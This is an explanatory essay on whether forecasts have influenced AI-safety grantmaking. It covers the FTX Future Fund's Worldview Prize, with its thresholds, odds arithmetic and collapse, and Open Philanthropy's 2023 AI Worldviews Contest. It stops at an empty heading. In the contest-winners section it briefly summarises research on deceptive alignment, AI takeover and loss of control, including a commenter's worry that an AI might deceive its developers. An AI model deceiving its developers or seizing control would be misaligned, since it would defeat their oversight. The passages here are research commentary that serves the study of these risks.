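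The records provide little evidence about whether forecasts change grants. Predictions go into the database only after a grant has been approved, so it wouldn't show whether a low forecast had led someone to reject a proposal. Many of the predictions are also about milestones such as hiring, which a grantee can meet without making AI any safer. In 2025, Open Philanthropy made a general statement about the influence of forecasting, describing it as "a useful tool for our own decision-making" and mentioning these predictions.

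### The weight of Metaculus in Karnofsky's timelines

Open Philanthropy's best-known public reasoning about when advanced AI will arrive gives no weight to Metaculus forecasts. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, estimated the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He based his estimates on technical reports, many of which Open Philanthropy had produced to inform its grants for the long-term future.

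| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors report | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors report | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own credence | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The biological anchors report estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain, and when someone could afford to. The semi-informative priors report uses only basic facts, such as how long people have tried to build transformative AI and how much they have invested. A simple average of the three sources would give 57% by 2100. Karnofsky's figure is about ten points higher, which suggests that he gave the semi-informative priors report less weight than the other two. He used that report mainly to argue that transformative AI this century shouldn't seem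 far-fetched.

The survey estimate is the only one in the table that came from a large group of people. Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers surveyed hadn't thought very hard about the question, and thought that relying only on people who build AI would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Forecasting AI seemed to Karnofsky more like modelling elections or trading in financial markets than like an academic subject. Karnofsky relied on the in-house reports, most of which outside experts had reviewed, though someone who saw forecasting that way might have turned to a forecasting platform. The post doesn't mention Metaculus.

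Open Philanthropy had already looked into how far it should trust long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past attempts, partly because many forecasts were too vague to be judged right or wrong. This may help explain why the funder built its own models. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside review, found Karnofsky's probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. The review is a useful check on Karnofsky's reasoning, but it isn't independent evidence about when AI will arrive.

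In the discussion of Tereick's announcement, a commenter named Habryka guessed that work on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay also gave AGI timelines as an example of useful forecasting, but conceded that certain reports or expert opinions might deserve much more of the credit than prediction markets. Karnofsky's post fits the view that reports or expert opinions mattered more.

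### Spending faster in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving did publish something close to a before-and-after record for its global health giving. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and later raised this to $1 billion. The main reason it gave was that it now expected more future giving from Good Ventures and other funders. But this forecast about donors was the funder's own, not a crowd forecast.

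Its explanation for spending faster on AI safety is less exact. It cited earlier expected dates for transformative AI without giving probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from those dates and how much from having more money to give.

EA Funds wants a similar surge in AI safety. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, initially with about $1 million, to pay for new projects. It argues mainly that too few organisations are able to use the money that is coming. For the timing, it relies on Nan Ransohoff, who argues that the next 12 to 18 months will do much to determine whether the field grows large enough in time. This is one person's forecast about philanthropy, and a funder could accept it without expecting AGI any sooner.

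Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has one fund that spends now on global catastrophic risks and another that invests donations until they can do the most good, which Founders Pledge says may take decades. Donors can split their money between the two according to their own "beliefs and predictions" about when it will do the most good, and they could take those predictions from Metaculus or any other source.

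A Founders Pledge employee, speaking personally in the discussion of Abramovitch's essay, said the organisation had paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone the employee interviewed beforehand regarded good forecasts as more or less a side-effect. They valued the work of making them, such as writing useful questions and bringing important disagreements into the open. A funder could get these benefits from a forecast that changed none of its grants. The employee also knew of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%.

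Longview asks donors to trust its grantmakers' expertise and speed. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, can act on urgent opportunities within days. That leaves little time to commission a forecasting panel, so a grantmaker who wanted a crowd forecast for such a decision would probably have to use an existing one.

### Confidentiality and hindsight

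Crowd forecasts may have had more influence than anyone can show. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that much of the influence of forecasting research on particular decision-makers is not public. This is plausible, since grant decisions can involve confidential plans and frank opinions about people. But outsiders hear about private successes mainly from people who produce or fund forecasts, and who have little reason to publicise forecasts that everyone ignored. The institute also has a financial interest in forecasting being seen as influential, since Open Philanthropy had granted it more than $6 million by early 2024.

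Public citations have a different weakness, because people usually write down their reasons after making up their minds. Suppose one grant decision in ten depends on a forecast, and the funder cites the forecast in 90% of those cases, but also cites a convenient forecast in 60% of the cases where it had already decided. Then a citation raises the chance that the forecast mattered from 10% to only about 14%. The true rates are unknown, but a citation is weak evidence whenever funders tend to cite forecasts that agree with them. The evidence would be much stronger if a funder changed its plans after a forecast went against them.

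Some influence may also be too gradual to show up in any one decision. In the discussion of Tereick's announcement, Ozzie Gooen wrote that forecasting had been valuable for decisions in effective altruism. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI developments, said he would love this to be true and was open to being persuaded by a compelling analysis. Gooen answered by comparing much of forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to a clear and large decision but steers organisations in better directions. Funders could supply the analysis Lifland wanted with fairly little work. Before opening a commissioned forecast, staff could write down which grant they intend to make and its size, then record what they did after reading the forecast. Even if the forecasts stayed secret, the funder could publish how often the grant changed.

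## The Future Fund's prize for moving its probabilities

On September 23, 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that would change its mind about AI. It published three probabilities and, for each, the new values that would earn a prize. This might have produced a rare before-and-after record of an argument changing a funder's plans, but FTX collapsed about halfway through the contest.

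Beckstead and colleagues had two reasons for offering the prize. They thought it "really possible" that their concern with AI was a mistake, that they should be even more concerned, or that they were funding the wrong kind of work, and finding out could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to learn whether large prizes are a good way to buy knowledge. Some people say that speculation about AI is plainly wrong and that experts could explain why but don't take the time. The fund hoped to test this claim by offering experts money to explain.

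### The rules

| Proposition | Credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically limits its future potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An essay that moved a credence to one of these thresholds would win $500,000. Moving either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million, and the fund could pay an intermediate amount for a shift between those levels. All three credences were Beckstead's own, although the announcement called them "our current position".

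Essays could win money without moving the fund's probabilities. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 each for the three analyses that most informed its views, and $15,000 each for the next three to ten. These smaller prizes would total at least $195,000, though the fund could award fewer of them if someone won a large prize.

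Entrants had until December 23 to publish original work on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, three discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI, or to publish it elsewhere and send in a form. The fund did not promise to read every entry or explain its decisions, and it did not allow appeals. It expected the winner of a large prize to publish an essay, attract attention from people the staff trusted, probably talk to the staff, and then change the staff's minds. It would not pay for work that it thought harmful to publish.

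The lower thresholds for AGI by 2043 and by 2100 were each half of Beckstead's credence for that date, so one essay could have reached both by arguing convincingly that AGI was half as likely throughout the century. In that case, the rules allowed the fund to pay the author only the larger prize.

The wording of the first proposition excluded a danger that the fund considered serious. The announcement named two new problems that advanced AI could cause: loss of control to AI systems, and concentration of power among whoever has the best AI. The prize covered only loss of control. Beckstead clarified two borderline cases in the comments. He said it would count as a catastrophe if AGI locked humanity into a future that was pleasant by today's standards but had 1% or less of its potential value, but not if AGI faithfully carried out someone's values and the future went badly because those values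 were mistaken.

A commenter called TruePath pointed out that an essay could argue for a high probability of catastrophe "due to" AGI without showing that AGI made catastrophe any more likely. If AGI is likely to exist and a devastating nuclear war is fairly likely anyway, AGI will probably have played some part in the events leading to the war, perhaps by supplying intelligence to the people who launch the missiles. Comparing the chance of extinction with AGI to the overall chance of extinction, as TruePath suggested, would have closed this loophole.

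### Beckstead's reasons for his credences

Beckstead based the 15% mainly on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the argument that AI will seize power into premises and gives each a probability. Beckstead thought the probabilities were reasonable and the final figure was perhaps somewhat low.

That final figure was a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, as Carlsmith recalled in a 2023 essay about how beliefs on AI should change. It included a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so the chance of catastrophe if such AI existed was about 8%. If Beckstead had adopted the report's numbers, his credence would have fallen almost to the 7% threshold. But Carlsmith had decided soon after publishing that 5% was too low. He expected that if he faced machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be "more than 8% scared". By May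 2022 he had raised his estimate to above 10%, which implies a conditional probability above 15% if the 65% stays the same. Carlsmith admits that trusting one's future fear is a judgement call, since some fears, such as a phobia of flying, are poor guides to danger.

Beckstead's reasons for his AGI dates were more varied:

- He had long believed that computers would eventually be able to do what brains do.
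- He started from a kind of prior called a beta-geometric distribution. It describes a project with an unknown chance of success each year, where every year of failure is evidence that the chance is low. In the simplest version, after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, this gives 24% by 2043. Beckstead preferred the version in Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which gives 8% by 2036.
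- He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades but was less sure about later ones, so he put more probability on the earlier decades.
- He was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. His range ran from what a brain uses up to a few factors of ten less than evolution used, and he treated each factor of ten as about equally likely.
- Recent progress had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such early dates had moved him far from his other models.

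Beckstead gave the remaining 40% to no AGI by 2100, which could result from technological stagnation, a lack of data or hardware, or difficulties he hadn't thought of. He noted that he was citing Open Philanthropy's reports heavily. An essay that refuted one of those reports could have moved him, and it would also have been a problem for Open Philanthropy, a larger funder.

### How much evidence each prize required

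Evidence acts on odds, so odds are the best way to compare the thresholds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

At 15%, the odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176. At 35% they are 0.538, which is 3.1 times as high. An essay therefore had to present evidence 3.1 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The fund published no such factors, but they follow from its thresholds:

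| Proposition | Move | Prize | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% to 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 |
| | 15% to 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 |
| | 15% to 3% | $1.5 million | 5.7 |
| | 15% to 75% | $1.5 million | 17 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 10% | $500,000 | 2.3 |
| | 20% to 45% | $500,000 | 3.3 |
| | 20% to 3% | $1.5 million | 8.1 |
| | 20% to 75% | $1.5 million | 12 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% to 30% | $500,000 | 3.5 |

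People who thought the fund too worried could win the same prize with weaker evidence than people who thought it too relaxed. The gap was widest for the top prizes on catastrophe, where an optimist had to lower the fund's odds by a factor of 5.7 and a pessimist had to raise them by a factor of 17, which is three times as large.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested paying a fixed sum per bit of information instead. If one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds, the move from 15% to 7% is 1.2 bits, so its $500,000 prize works out to about $407,000 per bit. At that rate, reaching 35% would earn about $650,000, reaching 3% about $1 million and reaching 75% about $1.7 million. Sempere's main complaint was about smaller shifts. Most people would rather have a certain $50,000 than a 10% chance of $500,000, so a prize paid only at a threshold motivates them less than the same expected sum paid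 in proportion to the shift. The order of entries would also matter with a threshold. If two equally strong essays together moved Beckstead from 15% to 35%, the first would take him only to 24% and the second would reach the threshold. The rules partly dealt with this by letting the fund split a prize between essays that reached a threshold together.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less to a funder than Sempere's scheme implied. A shift a tenth of the way to a threshold affects only about a tenth as many dollars, and improves the use of each by only about a tenth as much, so it is worth about a hundredth of the full shift. To see this, take a funder that divides its budget between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI. If each kind of spending has logarithmic returns, the funder should split the money in proportion to its credences. When its credence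 in early AGI moves from p to q, the gain from changing the split is

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

Moving from 50% to 51% gains 0.0002, and moving from 50% to 60% gains 0.02, a hundred times as much.

By this measure, too, the fund underpaid for upward shifts. Going from 20% to 45% on AGI by 2043 is worth over four times as much as going from 20% to 10%, but the prize for each was $500,000. Tripling the prize for extreme shifts fits Cotton-Barratt's argument better: going to 75% is worth 4.4 times as much as going to 45%, and going to 3% is worth 3.5 times as much as going to 10%. Sempere accepted that large shifts could be much more valuable, but thought the fund shouldn't necessarily reward what it valued most, because rewarding changes of mind invites distortions that rewarding information does not.

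The fund gave simpler reasons for wanting large shifts. They have clearer consequences for its work, and judges can recognise them more easily.

### How likely a win could be

Beckstead could not consistently have thought that someone would probably win the upward prizes. If he expected future evidence to raise his probability on average, he should have raised it already. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the mathematical version, which is that a new observation may raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis but on average leaves it unchanged.

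This sets a limit on large increases. Imagine that Beckstead stops looking at evidence the first time his credence in catastrophe reaches 35%, if it ever does. In those cases his final credence is at least 35%, and in all others it is at least zero. The average over all cases must still be 15%, so

P(ever reaching 35%) × 35% ≤ 15%,

which gives at most 15 ÷ 35, or 43%. For 75%, the limit is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. These limits are arithmetic from the fund's numbers, and the fund didn't publish them. Carlsmith states the general rule: nobody should see more than a 1-in-x chance that their credence will ever grow x-fold.

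The limit is much looser for downward shifts. Someone at 15% is 85% confident that there will be no catastrophe, and would be 93% confident at the 7% threshold, so the chance they assign to ever reaching it can be at most 85 ÷ 93, or 91%. For the 3% threshold, the limit is 88%. If Beckstead had been certain of eventually reaching either 7% or 35%, moving in small steps, he should have given only a 29% chance to reaching 35% first. The optimists therefore needed weaker evidence and, by Beckstead's own probabilities, were also more likely to succeed.

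The limits cover everything he might ever learn, so the chance that an essay written within three months would move him to 35% should have been well below 43%. When a commenter asked how likely anyone was to win, Beckstead said the team was "very unsure" and pointed to markets on Manifold.

An entrant who disagreed with Beckstead could reasonably be more hopeful. Take a pessimist who puts catastrophe at 80% and agrees with Beckstead about what each piece of evidence would mean. If catastrophe is coming, the chance that the evidence brings Beckstead to 35% at some point could be as high as 100%. If it isn't, the chance is at most 33%. The pessimist can therefore put the overall chance of Beckstead reaching 35% as high as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 87%. *Posterior Probabilities* also shows that evidence raises the probability of the true hypothesis on average, so people who are right have some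 reason to expect others to move toward their view. But this depends on both sides reading the evidence in the same way, and much of the criticism of the contest came from people who doubted that they and Beckstead did.

### The superforecaster jury

Entrants also had to trust the fund to admit that it had changed its mind. Its staff acknowledged that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might be reluctant to call the spending a mistake. The fund therefore included the superforecaster panel, which would be chosen by Good Judgment and reach its verdicts independently.

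The panel would read some of the most upvoted or nominated entries to find authors who would have won if superforecasters had run the contest. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone a $500,000 or $1.5 million prize, the fund would pay that person $200,000 or more, for up to one entrant per proposition. The fund would also award any smaller prizes the panel recommended. The panel could not block winners the fund had chosen. An author who deserved $1.5 million might receive only $200,000 through the panel.

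The lack of a long-range track record matters less for this lay jury than for a panel forecasting AGI, because a juror mainly judges whether an argument should change a fair-minded reader's view. Still, the commenter Guy Raveh doubted that anyone is reliably good at reasoning under uncertainty in fields they have no expertise in. Another commenter, rgb, thought the panel was a credible sign of good faith but warned that outsiders might assume FTX had made up the word "superforecaster".

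The thresholds would also have been hard to apply to jurors who started from different credences. The eight forecasters in *Conditional Trees*, for example, were far less worried than Beckstead. Someone who began at 1% on the fund's first proposition would have to multiply their odds by 53 to reach 35%, and would already be below the lower thresholds. The rules avoided this problem by letting the jurors decide whether an essay had "sufficiently shifted" their credences.

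The jury was a weaker check on which essays got read, because it would see mainly popular ones. Commenters disagreed about whether popularity on these forums was a good filter. Geoffrey Miller thought votes and criticism would help the judges because many experts on the subject use the forums. Raveh replied that the only experts there already shared the fund's worries or were more pessimistic. A third commenter pointed to a recent Open Philanthropy essay contest in which about half the winners had got almost no attention on the forum, and argued that Open Philanthropy found them because it had promised to read everything. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted someone less worried about AI on the main panel, perhaps one of the superforecasters, which would have given a sceptic a say over the full prizes.

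### Whether anyone could know what would move Beckstead

Within a day of the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's mind, and many of them did.

Raveh thought it "kinda weird and unproductive" to spend so much on changing one person's views when the money could reward arguments that persuade many people. The fund had anticipated a similar question in its announcement, where it said it was judging by its own probabilities because that would teach it the most. That is a good reason for a funder buying advice only if the person whose mind changes also controls the grants. Beckstead's colleagues and the donors might have disagreed with him, so an essay that persuaded him might have affected the fund's spending less than the size of the prize suggested.

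Several people said they didn't know which arguments to make. Habryka had started writing a case for higher risk, then realised that Beckstead had probably read the same arguments and must disagree because of some other belief. Beckstead replied that entrants could explain which of the probabilities in Carlsmith's report were wrong, or propose different premises with their own probabilities. Small changes to the probability of each premise can greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If an argument has five premises and each has a 68% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 15%. Raising each premise's probability to 81% brings the conclusion's to 35%, and lowering each to 59% brings it to 7%.

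Yonatan Cale thought that changing Beckstead's mind might take a conversation. He also worried that if nobody won, the fund might conclude that offering $1.5 million had turned up no flaws in its position, when the entrants had been answering arguments it didn't hold. Suppose there was a 10% chance, if the fund was badly wrong, that someone would write the decisive essay in time and the judges would accept it, and no chance of a winner if the fund was right. An unclaimed prize would then raise the odds that the fund was right by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Cale put his own probability of doom at 80% or higher and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade him to lower it to the fund's numbers.

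The most detailed criticism came from the commenter nostalgebraist, who said experts would be more willing to enter if the fund explained why earlier expert criticism had changed so little. Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review the reports that Beckstead cited. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he believed his main thesis, that this could be the most important century in history, more strongly than before. Nostalgebraist judged all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report to be strongly negative. Five people reviewed the final version of another report, on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Three of them were academic economists, and two of those were strongly negative. One of the two, Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low".

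Tom Davidson, who wrote both reports, answered that he had published a response to each review and that nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound harsher than they were. Joseph Halpern, for example, had called the priors report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. Davidson also pointed out that Halpern, like Alan Hájek and a co-author in another review, objected to using a single precise probability and didn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low. He agreed that two of the economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. He thought the reviews showed that experts still disagreed on some points but that the reports had missed no major consideration.

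Davidson is right that an objection to precision gives no reason to move from 20% to 10%, but this means that such an objection, however good, could not have won a threshold prize, only the $200,000 prize for a critique or a smaller one. His reply also leaves out the third review of the priors report, by Robin Hanson, which was more relevant to Beckstead's credence. Hanson trusted that kind of model more for estimating the median date of AGI than for estimating the chance of an early arrival, and the 8% by 2036 that Beckstead cited is an estimate of early arrival.

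### The deadline, the scope and the pull towards disagreement

Linch Zhang tentatively guessed that the fund would have got better essays if it had allowed six months or a year, because people with jobs need notice and new ideas take time. Linch expected a three-month contest to attract mainly people who already had an argument in mind or written down. The first prominent entry, porby's *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, fits that description. It takes about half an hour to read, and porby posted it five days after the announcement. The fund had chosen a short deadline because it wanted answers quickly. As a compromise, Peter Wildeford suggested running the contest again the next year if nobody won the top prizes.

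Others thought the contest was about the wrong questions. The fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but Michael Dickens pointed out that someone who proved this couldn't win any of the threshold prizes. He also thought it would be easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of a solution by a factor of ten than to lower its 15% probability to 1.5%, even though both changes would affect the value of its grants equally. He was probably right that the first would be easier, given how uncertain such cost estimates are. Beckstead replied that the fund wanted to start with something it could explain and judge relatively cleanly.

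The probability of catastrophe also depends partly on what funders do about it. If an essay convinced the fund that the risk was 35%, the fund might spend more on safety, which would lower the risk. Greg Colbourn, who raised this, thought it would be easier to argue for over 35% if the question assumed no further progress in safety. Emrik, an essay writer, noticed that someone who solved the technical problem of making AGI safe would also lower Beckstead's credence, and could win a prize without making any forecast.

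Emrik objected more generally, in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, that the prize would draw people away from working on solutions. A commenter replied that learning about the probability was especially valuable to this fund, which might focus almost entirely on AI if someone won the largest prize. Porby later described the time spent on that entry as "strictly additive", since it replaced only work unrelated to AI. This is some evidence against Emrik's worry, though it comes from only one person.

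A prize for changing someone's mind also gives entrants a reason to disagree. Beckstead and colleagues admitted this in a footnote, but thought it hard to avoid because they wanted information that would change their decisions. They noted that people who agreed with them could still win the $200,000 reference prize. Jay Bailey, a commenter, worried about motivated reasoning and planned to work out his own probabilities before looking at the fund's. Sempere argued that an author with evidence on both sides would do best to present only the evidence that supported crossing a prize threshold. A reader who knows this should discount one-sided essays, which makes it harder for an honest author to cross the threshold.

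The philosopher Pablo Stafforini argued that the fund should also pay for essays that made its existing beliefs more secure, since these could change its decisions too. A funder that no longer expects to change its mind has less reason to hold money back or run more contests. Beckstead thought this reasonable, but said it would have made the contest harder to explain. He also thought seeing the best arguments against the fund's views was the main way to make those views more robust. On that reasoning, a failed attempt to change Beckstead's mind would still have been useful to the fund, but its author would have received little or nothing unless it won one of the smaller prizes.

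### The collapse of FTX

On November 10, 2022, six weeks before the deadline, the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many it had promised. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had supplied the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. According to a Reuters report reposted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

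By then, many people had already written entries. The EA Forum's list of posts tagged for the contest, *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), has about twenty essays, including five by one author who argues that AGI is far off. One draft, posted on the day of the bankruptcy, has "aborted WIP" (work in progress) in its title. LessWrong's list of the same name has others, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI would change the world without taking it over. So the offer attracted arguments from people both less and more worried than the fund.

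In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described having spent a couple of weeks researching an entry, with five more planned, and asked whether another funder might step in. Miller, who was also drafting an essay, answered that the $1.5 million had always seemed unlikely to be won and that the smaller prizes were the realistic incentive. He proposed replacing the scheme with $1 million in fixed awards: $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 for the top three essays, and $50,000 each for ten more. A funder would then know the cost in advance, and good essays would win whether or not they changed anyone's probability.

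On November 21, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, invited people who had written entries for the Future Fund's prize to enter a new, smaller contest with different judges and winning criteria. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, recommended the new contest in a note added to the original announcement. He also wrote that it was "very unlikely" that the Future Fund's prizes, including the six it had guaranteed, would be paid.

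## Open Philanthropy's essay contest without thresholds

Open Philanthropy launched its own contest on March 10, 2023, keeping two of the Future Fund's three questions and offering much less money, $225,000 in total. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe through loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less.

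A panel of Open Philanthropy employees would choose the six essays that most informed their thinking, and no essay had to move anyone's probability to a set level. An essay could inform the panel by changing a panelist's central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution, by clarifying a concept, or by finding a point of disagreement that showed which research to do next. Considerations that changed a panelist's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision, and clearer concepts for 33%.

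The shape of a forecast matters because two people can agree on a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and still plan differently. If the 20% is spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of AGI is about 1.1% a year. If it all falls in the first five years, the chance is about 4.4% a year during that period, and a funder has much more reason to hurry. An essay that moved Beckstead from the first view to the second would not have changed his 20% estimate, so it would have won no threshold prize.

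Before the contest, the panelists' credences ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The least worried panelist would have had to multiply the odds of catastrophe by 19 to agree with the most worried one. The Future Fund had offered $1.5 million for a change by a factor of 17. A single pair of thresholds could not have suited this panel, because its most worried member was already well above the Future Fund's upper threshold of 35%.

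### Judges from inside the funder

Open Philanthropy kept the panelists anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one panelist's beliefs. The panelists came from its global health team and its longtermist team, which works on risks to humanity's long-term future. All were employees, and Thorstad objected to this, as he had with the Future Fund's panel. He wrote that a foundation running a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other seats with outside experts.

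Schukraft replied that he also worried about groupthink and had considered outside judges. He decided against them because the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent. A commenter, Larks, agreed, saying that an essay would be no use to the funder if it won over an outside judge with arguments the funder rejected. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are compelling. Another commenter, David Mathers, suggested that the funder could commit to acting on the judgement of a more diverse group, even where its own staff disagreed.

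Larks is right if the aim is to learn what would change the staff's minds. But if the staff share a mistake, they are likely to underrate the essays that expose it. The Future Fund had planned for this problem with its superforecaster jury, and Open Philanthropy's contest had no equivalent.

### The winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning essays, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The prizes totaled $225,000, or about $1,700 per entry. Five of the six essays argue for a lower chance of catastrophe, and the sixth argues that AGI is further away than many people in AI safety think.

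Quintin Pope won a first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which its good behaviour no longer holds. People who expect one often point to how abruptly humans overtook other animals, but Pope attributes that jump to features of evolution that AI training doesn't share. Pope argues that human abilities grew quickly once people could pass substantial knowledge between generations, whereas AI developers already train their systems on accumulated knowledge. Pope also argues that developers could manage two other ways an AI's abilities might jump. A commenter, Max H, objected that the danger starts when an AI can reflect on its training and deceive people, which a fairly small jump near human level could make possible.

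David Wheaton won a second prize for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well during training only to pursue different goals later. Wheaton argues that an AI would probably understand what its developers want before it formed long-term goals, so training would steer it towards their goals and it would have no reason to deceive them.

The other second prize went to Zach Freitas-Groff, whose *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* starts from reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble an AI takeover in some way. The frequency of these events gives a starting probability, which Freitas-Groff uses to argue for a lower risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the results, considered this very weak evidence even if the reasoning was basically right. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and no past event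 closely resembles AGI.

Michael Cohen won a third prize for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Cohen argues that even a very advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not wipe out humanity, because it would act much as those people would. This argument lowers the estimated risk from one way of building AI, but gives little reassurance about systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward.

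The last winner, Alex Bates, divided the path to catastrophe into stages and combined survey answers about each one. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that most plausible combinations give a low risk, but a few very high ones pull up the average. Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been that average, 9.7%, rather than the lower figure Bates got from a geometric mean of the odds. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which he said has the best record on complex events, but thought the bigger problem was that Bates treated answers about different stages as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of two stages and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Treating the stages as independent mixes the two forecasters' answers at random, which lowers the average to 25%.

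### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

The other first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is publicly known. The argument has three premises:

1. If investors expected AGI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high.
2. Those rates are low. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.
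3. Bond markets are very good at combining what investors know.

It follows that AGI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. Anyone who rejects the third premise should expect to make money by betting that interest rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that correcting the price of US government bonds alone would be worth about $1 trillion.

The first premise comes from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

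r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), g is economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a jump later. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings. If growth is certain, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

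Since nobody is certain about AGI, Chow and colleagues also built a model with probabilities. They took yearly chances of transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast and used Beckstead's 15% as the chance of catastrophe. AI that goes well brings 30% growth, and AI that goes badly brings extinction. The model's 30-year rate is 2.8% without AGI and 5.9% with Cotra's dates. Other dates give these results:

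| Chance of AGI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 (Future Fund's lower threshold) | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 (Beckstead's credence) | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (upper threshold, close to Cotra's dates) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

This is because a dollar that a bond pays in thirty years is worth nothing to people AGI has killed, and very little to people whose incomes have grown 30% a year for a decade. Almost all the bond's value therefore comes from futures without AGI. Cotra's dates leave about a 37% chance of such a future, so the bond should sell for little more than 37% of its usual price, which raises the buyer's return by roughly three percentage points a year. Raising the chance that AGI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the model's interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so interest rates can't help answer the contest's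 second question.

Interest rates are also an imprecise measure of how likely investors think AGI is by 2043. In the model, raising the chance of AGI by then from 10% to 20% changes the 30-year rate by 0.6 percentage points. The actual rate rose by 2 points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and monetary policy. Even with no chance of AGI, the model's rate is 1.2 points above the actual rate, a larger gap than the whole effect of Beckstead's 20%. The essay is therefore good evidence that bond investors did not expect AGI within ten years, but weak evidence about whether their credence matched Beckstead's.

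#### Objections to the argument

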